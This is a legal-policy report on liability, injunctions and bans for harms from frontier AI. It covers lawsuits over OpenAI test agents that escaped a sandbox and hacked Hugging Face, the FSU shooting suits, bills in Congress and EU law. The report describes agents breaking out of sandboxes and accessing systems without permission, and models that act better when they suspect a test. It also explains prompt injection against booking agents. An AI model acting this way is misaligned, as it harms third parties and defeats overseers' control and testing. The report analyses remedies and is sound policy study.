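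Weil would also have legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. Weil admits that this is partly regulation in advance, and even his system would stop some deployments before they hurt anyone. The requirement amounts to a licence from an insurer, which, unlike a regulator, would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk.

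### The case against stopping AI in advance

A ban can also hurt third parties, although the victims are harder to see. Weil thinks American regulation has almost entirely stifled the development of nuclear power since the 1970s, even though nuclear plants have proved much safer than coal or gas plants. Regulation was not the only reason nuclear plants were expensive to build, but where coal plants ran instead, people breathed the smoke without having agreed to it. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious. The public will blame an agency for approving a system that later kills people, but few patients know that a medicine could have arrived two years earlier.

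Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose holding back a model for a year would cost the world $50 billion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of the catastrophe by more than one in 2,000. Many people who worry about AI would expect a larger reduction. But if the developer releases the same model with the same safeguards a year later, the delay has only postponed the risk.

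Regulators may also not know what to require. Weil points out that engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, so an agency can write that knowledge into rules, but nobody knows how to build AI systems that stay safe however capable they become. He writes that no rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability would ensure safety. This is a strong objection to approval by checklist, since an agency might approve a dangerous model because it had passed every test, but a much weaker objection to a ban, since officials can forbid a system without knowing how to make it safe.

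An agency may also end up serving the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because they can use it to keep competitors out. An approval process that cost $100 million would be a minor expense for OpenAI but would put a small rival out of business. The agency would also need to hire people who understand frontier models, most of whom have worked for the developers or hope to. Private reviewers have a similar problem if the developer chooses and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to risky ones. Courts have less of this problem because judges rarely see the same company often enough to depend on it.

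Finally, an American ban might move the same experiments to a country with weaker controls. Americans could then face as much danger as before and have less say over it. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* contrasts Florida's approach with the Trump administration's preference for light regulation while the United States competes with China. In a December 2025 executive order, the administration said AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

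But heavy liability could also drive developers abroad, and Weil concedes that tort law does not solve this problem. He suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is feasible. Without one, an American victim of a foreign developer could collect only from the developer's American assets. The risk that developers will move abroad is therefore a reason to want international agreement whichever remedy a country chooses. It is a stronger objection to a ban that binds one country, or one company, and leaves its closest competitors free.

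### Florida's motion against OpenAI

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to impose something close to prior approval on one company, OpenAI. He filed the motion in the Highlands County circuit court, as part of a lawsuit the state had brought against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June (Stan, *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*, 2026). A federal judge had recently sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

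The motion seeks a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). It also asks the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from collecting young children's data without their parents' consent, and forbid misleading claims about safety. OpenAI would also have to stop the chatbot from using human-like language, including the first person, and from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

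Reports differ on what the main request would stop. Stan describes an order against development. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*, citing Bloomberg Law, says it would require OpenAI to get authorisation before launching new models. The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk'* (2026), an opinion article, says existing models could stay in Florida, but OpenAI could release future ones there only if it met the state's terms. The difference matters to third parties because an order that applied only to releases would not have stopped OpenAI from testing the internal prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

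As evidence, the motion cites that attack, the Medicare intrusion, attempted hacks of American government websites and an attack on RubyGems, a code-sharing service. It also cites the industry's own warnings. OpenAI's leaders had publicly supported slowing down, and the state argues that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew do so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A company might want such an order if it thought slowing down was wise but did not trust itself, or its competitors, to do so voluntarily.

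OpenAI did not join the request. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. He also said OpenAI wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That is a fair objection to the motion, since Google or Anthropic could carry on while OpenAI waited for approval, but it is not a reason to let OpenAI decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

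The motion was still pending on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. That day, four advocacy groups filed a broader lawsuit in San Francisco against five AI companies. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. Including more companies partly answers OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, but the suit still leaves out foreign developers. Eight states had also sued OpenAI in October, seeking penalties and an order that would bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

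### How a court would decide

American courts treat an injunction as an exceptional remedy. In *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case from 2006, the US Supreme Court said that a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must show that the harm is irreparable, that damages would be inadequate, that the balance of hardship favours an order, and that the order would not damage the public interest. A plaintiff who wants an order before trial must also show that they are likely to win. Florida's courts use a similar test for temporary injunctions.

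Even if Florida wins its lawsuit, that might not justify a freeze on development. Its case rests largely on its law against deceptive trade practices and on the claim that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public safety. Many of the alleged victims are children and other users. If OpenAI misled parents, the natural remedy is to make it stop, and it can do that while still training models. The break-ins are a better reason to restrict development, but the best-known victims, Hugging Face and the Australian government, are not in Florida.

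A plaintiff seeking an injunction against an AI deployment that might cause human extinction could easily show that the harm would be irreparable, but would struggle to show that it was likely. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups sought to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could injure whales. The US Supreme Court held that irreparable harm had to be likely, not just possible. It also gave great weight to the Navy's need for realistic training, and lifted the restrictions. No court would call a catastrophe likely if its probability were one in 1,000, even if it would kill 8 billion people and the risk therefore amounted to 8 million expected deaths.

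Some judges have considered the size of the harm. In 1981, in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services*, the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order that closed a hazardous-waste site and made its owner dig up the waste. The site had a state permit, and the worst that the village feared had not happened, but experts had warned that the chemicals could leak or explode. Justice Ryan, concurring, wrote that the more severe the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be before a court intervenes. This rule is much better for AI than one that ignores every unlikely catastrophe. Florida may also get an injunction more easily than a private plaintiff, because courts there have sometimes presumed irreparable harm when a government seeks one to enforce the law.

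Whether damages would be adequate depends on which harm the court considers. Money can pay for rebuilt servers, but it cannot make copied medical records private again or undo a catastrophe. OpenAI can point to the Florida Attorney General's announcement in June that the lawsuit also sought damages on behalf of the people of Florida. The harms Florida can prove most easily are often ones that money can at least partly repair. It would have the most trouble proving that a catastrophe, which money could never repair, is likely.

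While OpenAI's training is paused, an order to stop it would impose little hardship on the company, but the order also seems less urgent. A court would not have to rely on the pause, because OpenAI could end it the day after the judge refused the motion. If the injunction outlasted the pause, the hardship could be severe, because competitors would keep improving their models while OpenAI looked for a reviewer the court would accept.

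A private plaintiff who gets a temporary injunction normally has to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. This gives the defendant protection rather like Calabresi and Melamed's rule four until the trial. A Florida court can excuse the state from posting a bond. The advocacy groups in San Francisco might have to post one if they sought an order before trial, and a bond that covered a freeze at five leading developers could run to billions of dollars.

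To assess the public interest, a judge would have to weigh the benefits of faster medical research, better defences against hackers and competition with China against the harm from break-ins and a small chance of disaster. Critics say regulators know too little to make that decision, and a county judge would have a smaller staff and less time. In its motion, Florida tries to avoid this problem by leaving the technical judgment to a third party, but the court would still have to decide who qualifies and what the approval must mean. Approval would be easy to get if "safety guardrails" only had to stop the model from helping with crude cyberattacks, but nobody could honestly give it if they had to guarantee that no agent would ever leave its sandbox.

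The requests about minors and advertising therefore seem more likely to succeed than the request to freeze development. A narrower order would suit the July attack better. The court could forbid OpenAI from testing agents' hacking abilities until an outside engineer had confirmed that the sandbox had no route to the internet. An engineer can check that condition, and the order would address a harm that has already happened while letting OpenAI keep developing models.

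### A ban until the public agrees

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. CBS News' *Major AI developers can't control their own tech, lawsuit alleges* describes the campaigners as "unlikely allies" who want a ban "for now".

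The same institute's 2023 open letter had called for developers to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A deadline can pass without anyone having become safer. The 2025 statement has no deadline, so the ban would last until both conditions were met, which might never happen.

The second condition resembles a property rule that the public holds collectively. If every scientist agreed that a system was safe but the public still did not want it, the developer could not proceed by offering to pay damages. The public could name a price for its support, such as a share of the profits or a guaranteed income for people who lost their jobs.

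It differs from an ordinary property right because no individual can sell it or hold out, and people who voted against superintelligence might receive nothing if the majority agreed to it. The statement also doesn't specify how to measure buy-in. A poll the institute published at the same time found that 64 per cent of American adults thought people should not develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it. But answers may change with the wording of the question, and Americans are a small part of the public at risk.

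The first condition, that scientists consider superintelligence safe, makes the ban harder to classify as a property rule, because the ban would stay if scientists still thought superintelligence unsafe, even if 90 per cent of the public wanted it. In that respect the ban would work like an inalienability rule, with scientists acting as a licensing agency. The public would therefore hold a collective veto but could not waive the safety requirement, except by electing a legislature that repealed it.

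Scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe until somebody has built it, so critics have some grounds for calling the safety requirement circular. But engineers can learn that a bridge design will collapse without building the bridge, and AI researchers could study weaker systems first. If they still could not explain why those systems broke out of their sandboxes, that would be a good reason not to build stronger ones. The requirement would be unreasonable if one doubtful scientist could block approval, but a broad consensus does not require unanimity. It might require discounting the opinions of scientists whose employers would profit from approval.

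A law based on the statement would also need a way to tell when a developer was about to break it. Nobody can know before training a model that it will not outperform all humans, so the law would have to use something inspectors can measure in advance, such as the computing power used in training or the abilities of the previous model. A limit on computing power would stop some harmless projects and miss a dangerous one that used a more efficient method. A lower limit would stop more dangerous projects but also more harmless ones. Weitzman's argument is a reason to set it low anyway if going slightly over it could be disastrous.

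## What third parties can claim or stop under current law

In the United States, a third party harmed by an AI system must usually prove that someone was at fault to get compensation, and public officials hold most of the power to stop a system. In the European Union, some victims will soon be able to claim compensation without proving fault, and the European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market. Neither jurisdiction requires frontier developers to get a licence before training or running a model.

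### What a stranger must prove

A negligence claim generally requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises (Keith, 2026, in *Panel*). Hugging Face could probably establish the duty easily, because OpenAI's own test created the danger, but the injury could be harder to establish.

In most states, third parties cannot recover in negligence for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without personal injury or property damage. Suppose an AI agent being tested shuts down the computers of a refrigerated warehouse. A company whose meat spoils can claim for the lost property. A restaurant that closes for two nights because the meat never arrived has lost only income, and it usually cannot recover it. If the meat was worth $50,000 and restaurants lost $450,000, the developer would owe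 at most $50,000 of the $500,000 in losses.

Judges worry that such claims would have no natural limit. The restaurant's waiters lose wages, and the taxi drivers who take its customers home lose fares. In a 1931 case about careless auditors, Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". California's highest court followed this reasoning in 2019, after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes for months. Local businesses lost customers but could not recover damages, because the leak had not damaged their property or injured them.

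Some courts make exceptions. In 1985, New Jersey's highest court let an airline sue after a chemical leak at a rail yard forced it to leave its terminal for 12 hours, because the railway could have foreseen harm to that particular business. This exception would do little to help most victims of AI agents, since a developer rarely knows whom an errant agent will harm.

It is also unclear how the rule applies to data. Courts have disagreed about whether erased or corrupted data counts as damaged property. Hugging Face could point to the servers it rebuilt and the code repository that agents altered as damage. The user whose private file the agents copied would have a weaker claim in negligence, because copying a file leaves the original intact, and might have to rely on privacy law.

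### The Florida State University shooting

The main test of whether a developer owes anything to people attacked by one of its users comes from Florida. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at Florida State University and wounded five other people. According to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026), Chabba's widow filed apparently the first lawsuit against OpenAI over the shooting on 10 May 2026, in federal court in Florida. She also sued the accused gunman, a student who had used ChatGPT.

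WLRN's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role* (2026) reports that the accused shooter allegedly asked ChatGPT how many victims it would take to make the news and when the student union was busiest. The family argues that anyone who considered all the conversations together would have realised he was planning an attack, and says ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT gave factual answers available across the internet and did not encourage harm. Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August.

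OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. In September, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field 2026) reports that in October OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT was a product or that a chatbot could be liable for the criminal use of factual information. The plaintiffs then amended their complaints, and on 25 November Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported that OpenAI had moved to dismiss the amended suits too. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would give the victims a legal claim.

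The victims' biggest problem may be establishing that OpenAI owed them a duty of care. American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court made an exception for a therapist whose patient threatens someone. But in 1991 a Florida appeals court refused to recognise such a duty for a psychiatrist, and OpenAI's relationship with a ChatGPT user is much more distant than a psychiatrist's with a patient.

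The families have a better argument if ChatGPT made the attack more likely than if it only failed to report it. Under Florida law, someone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk generally has a duty to take care. OpenAI would reply that the accused gunman, a student at the university, could have learned when the student union was busy without ChatGPT. That is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT gave him useful facts, but not to the claim that it reinforced his delusions by discussing them with him for months, which he could not have got from a web page. Even then, the families would have to show that he would not have attacked without ChatGPT, and that his decision to commit a crime did not break the chain of causation.

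Other victims rely on similar claims. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman who says ChatGPT worsened her stalker's delusions wants punitive damages and an injunction limiting what the chatbot may do. An individual can therefore ask for payment and a prohibition in the same case.

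In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman is suing the developer of a chatbot that allegedly altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists strict products liability and negligence among her claims. Causation is easier for her to argue than for the shooting victims, because she alleges harm from images the chatbot itself produced rather than from a separate physical attack.

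### Section 230 and free speech

AI companies have also borrowed two defences from social media companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but usually not Facebook.

Schonander and MacCarthy write in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (2026) that people generally accept that Section 230 does not cover generative AI, because the company's own model produces at least part of the answer. The statute's wording supports this view, since it protects a service from liability for information that someone else provided and counts anyone who helped create the information as a provider. A developer would have a stronger case for protection if its model repeated a web page word for word. Courts have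 not settled the question, and The Indian Express reports that it remains open in one of the current chatbot cases.

In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a mother's suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over her son's suicide. The company raised a First Amendment defence, but the judge said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also allowed product claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle before an appeals court could review the decision, so other judges do not have to follow it.

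Even if a chatbot's answers are speech, the Constitution does not protect all speech that helps a criminal. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and ChatGPT has many innocent uses. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Chabba's widow has told the court the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

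Neither defence should matter much after a break-in. Hugging Face would be complaining that OpenAI's agents entered its servers, not that they published something.

### Hacking laws and the order nobody at Hugging Face sought

A company whose systems are broken into can avoid the legal limits on recovering economic loss by suing under a hacking law. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a victim to claim the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring its systems if its losses reach $5,000 in a year. Hugging Face's forensic bills would probably count.

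But the Act's main offences require someone to access a computer intentionally, and OpenAI did not mean its agents to enter Hugging Face. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the need to prove intent could limit such laws, because Congress wrote them for human offenders. The Act also bars civil claims for negligent software design. A victim that could prove only that a developer had built a sandbox carelessly would have to rely on state negligence law, which may not cover its losses.

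California's hacking law also lets computer owners sue, but Hugging Face has indicated that it will not take legal action. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI instead on 29 September. Its founder decided that "somebody" should, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The group wants a court to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* that LASST accuses OpenAI of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

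LASST is using California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions against violations of almost any other law. Since 2004, though, private plaintiffs have had to show they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. In 2023, California's highest court held that an organisation can meet the loss requirement if it had to divert staff time to deal with a practice that threatened its mission. The four groups that sued five AI companies in November make that argument, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*.

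Even if LASST wins, neither it nor Hugging Face will receive damages, because the Unfair Competition Law offers private plaintiffs only injunctions and the return of money. An injunction would mostly order OpenAI to follow a law that already binds it. This would still help third parties, because a judge could punish OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed. But the court would have to specify what OpenAI must do to prevent break-ins it does not intend.

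The request also shows that property rules are an awkward fit for these cases. A company whose servers are at risk can normally decide whether to enforce its rights. Hugging Face may prefer cooperation to a lawsuit, and its decision deserves some weight. But it cannot waive the rights of other companies that OpenAI's agents might reach.

### California's suit over the attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have to show that the state lost anything. He sued OpenAI on 16 November under the same Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says he also cites warning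 signs that OpenAI missed and its own warnings, going back nearly a decade, about cyberattacks by AI.

Bonta says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says California is singling it out over a problem that every major developer has found. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed them.

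The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe a total of $400,000, less than the company was spending each day to look for further incidents. The total could be much larger if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The state would receive the penalties, so they would not compensate Hugging Face. A court could also order OpenAI to return money it had acquired unfairly, but that would not cover the wages Hugging Face paid its security staff, because OpenAI never received that money.

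An injunction would probably matter more than the penalties. In its public nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the social value of that testing. This comparison helps the state more than one that counts the value of all OpenAI's testing, because OpenAI might keep most of that value by testing in a better sandbox. OpenAI could answer that no sandbox is perfectly safe, and that stricter controls would delay research that protects the public.

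KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law regulating frontier developers did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The law's duty to report a loss of control applies when someone dies or suffers bodily injury, which leaves a serious gap for third parties with other kinds of loss.

### Proposals in Congress

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which addresses the difficulty of proving intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of that law to an operator that knowingly runs an agent which recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

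Both standards require fault, but recklessness is harder to prove. It usually means ignoring a serious risk, while failing to use reasonable safeguards is close to ordinary negligence. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that, before the announcement, Hawley described the developer's side of the proposal as liability for reckless design. The later wording is better for victims. In a case like the July attack, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did it. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

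The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. A court could issue such an order before anyone suffered a loss, but developers would not need approval before starting a test. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help someone hurt in a shooting.

Contracts may affect who pays in the end. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term cannot stop a third party from suing the provider, but the provider might then demand that its customer cover any damages.

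Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, also says it would make damages claims easier. The proposal is therefore a liability rule, which requires payment for harm, but not necessarily a strict one, because a law can make suits easier either by removing the need to prove fault or by keeping that requirement and helping victims with evidence or causation.

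Two other proposals include strict liability more clearly. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists strict liability, defective design and failure to warn among the bill's grounds for suing developers. The bill therefore combines strict liability with a design-defect test that resembles proving carelessness, because a victim would have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible.

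The AI LEAD Act also contains a narrow prohibition. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a foreign developer could not deploy any AI system in the United States until it named an agent there to receive legal papers. The ban supports the duty to pay because it would let victims at least start a lawsuit.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, released in March 2026, would cover more kinds of harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that developers would face negligence and strict liability claims, including for financial harm and psychological anguish. The restaurant in the warehouse example might then be able to sue. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years.

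The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to slow or shut down models that the government considered too dangerous. Developers would have to build the technical means to do so and report incidents, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The government could act without a lawsuit or proof that a developer had been careless.

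Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control after winning the November elections.

### The European Union

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue over AI under national fault-based laws, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Under the proposal, victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output if this was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

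Third parties depend on national law for many claims, and their rights vary by country. French law generally compensates a financial loss caused by someone's fault. The main German rule covers only harm to listed interests, such as health and property, so a restaurant that lost only income would usually need another legal basis for its claim.

The new Product Liability Directive lets some victims claim compensation without proving fault. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on sale or into service after that date. It expressly covers software and AI systems. Bystanders can claim as well as buyers, but they must prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely.

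Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create a claim by themselves. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

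These limits would exclude almost everyone affected by the break-ins of 2026. Hugging Face, the security company and the Australian government are not individuals. The user whose file the agents copied is an individual, but copying does not destroy or corrupt a file. The directive probably also would not cover an internal prototype running on American servers, because nobody had put it on the market or into service in Europe.

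A European family in the position of the Florida victims could claim for a death, but would face an argument much like OpenAI's, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not liable under the earlier product law for wrongly advising readers, in a health tip, to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The family would have to show that ChatGPT itself was defective, not just that it supplied dangerous information.

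The directive is also less strict than it appears, because a developer can often escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal when a model does something new, though countries may remove it for particular kinds of product.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can tell developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, to comply with their duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million.

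A developer does not need the Commission's approval before launching a model, and third parties cannot force the Commission to act. A market restriction also does little about an unreleased prototype, since there is nothing to withdraw. The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. A test that escapes from a sandbox could arguably count as real-world testing, but the developer would say it never intended to test outside the sandbox.

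In the table, "both" means that a law can require payment and stop the activity.

| Law or proposal | Who is protected | Trigger | Payment or prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state negligence law | People owed a duty of care, mainly for injury and property damage | Lack of reasonable care that causes the harm | Mainly payment |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Victims of hacking with at least $5,000 in losses, for most civil claims | Mainly intentional access without permission | Both |
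| California Unfair Competition Law | The public, and private plaintiffs who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Prohibition, return of money, and penalties in state suits |
| California public nuisance law | The community | Unreasonable interference with a public right | Mainly prohibition |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) | Victims of hacking by agents | Recklessness for operators, lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | Both |
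| CLAIM Act (draft) | Third parties harmed by AI agents | Harm from a developer's agent | Payment |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | People harmed by AI products | A mixture of strict and fault-based grounds | Payment, plus a ban on foreign developers with no US agent |
| Trump America AI Act (draft) | People harmed by AI systems, including financially | Negligence or strict liability | Payment |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The public | The government considers a model too dangerous | Prohibition |
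| EU Product Liability Directive | Individuals, including bystanders | A defective product, with no need to prove fault | Payment |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The public in the EU | Breach of duties or a serious risk | Prohibition, backed by fines |

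## Applying the rules to five kinds of deployment

How well a legal rule works for an AI deployment depends largely on whether anyone can pay for the harm, whether victims can trace it, whether the developer can reverse the deployment, who knows most about the risk, and whether the people exposed share the benefit. The table gives short answers for five cases.

| Deployment | Can anyone pay for the harm? | Can victims trace it? | Can the developer reverse it? | Who knows the risk best? | Do the people exposed benefit? |
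|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial agent that costs a stranger money | Yes | Usually | Yes | The developer and its customer | Somewhat |
| Agents tested with internet access | Mostly, but not for copied private data | Often only if the developer tells them | It can stop the test but not recover the data | The developer | Yes, but mostly not from the live connection |
| Open release of a model's weights | Only if the harm is small | Rarely | No | Nobody, before release | Yes, many of them |
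| Model that may help make novel biological weapons | No | Perhaps not | It can withdraw access but not knowledge | The developer and government specialists | Yes, through medicine |
| Internal use of models to build their successors | Not in the worst cases | With difficulty | Yes, while it keeps control | The developer, almost alone | Later, if at all |

### An agent that costs a stranger money

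Suppose a travel company's AI agent mixes up two bookings and cancels a stranger's wedding reception, and the caterer loses $6,000. Nearly every argument favours making the company pay over banning booking agents. Nobody could have asked the caterer's permission in advance, the company can afford $6,000, and a ban would cost far more than such mistakes do. The objection from consent is also weak, because few caterers would fear a cancelled booking if they knew they would get the money back.

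However, American law often gives the caterer no compensation because the caterer has lost only income. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty of care would not cover an innocent mistake, so requiring compensation would take a broader change in the law.

The developer and the travel company might also disagree about who should pay. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that when the model was tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison. A customer who deliberately uses an agent to harm a stranger should bear most of the cost, but the developer is better placed to prevent mistakes that the same model makes for thousands of customers.

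The answer would change if those mistakes happened together. Agents can fall for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it published, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. If one hidden instruction on a popular booking site made a million agents each cancel a $6,000 order, the losses would reach $6 billion. Few companies could pay that, so a limit on how many agents could act at once would make more sense.

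### Agents tested with internet access

Some developers have made their agents much less likely to break out of a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weak sandbox. In most of them, a model could succeed only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1 per cent.

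That is still about 56 scenarios, and a developer that ran 13 times as many tests would have roughly as many escapes as before. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, since a model may behave better when it suspects a test.

Third parties get some benefit from these tests. An engineer at Firefox maker Mozilla told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for security flaws. But most of the benefit may not depend on a live internet connection. Suppose a test is worth $10 million with a live connection and $9 million with a simulated internet, and the live connection adds $3 million of expected harm. Switching to the simulation gives up $1 million of value and avoids $3 million of expected harm,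 for a net gain of $2 million.

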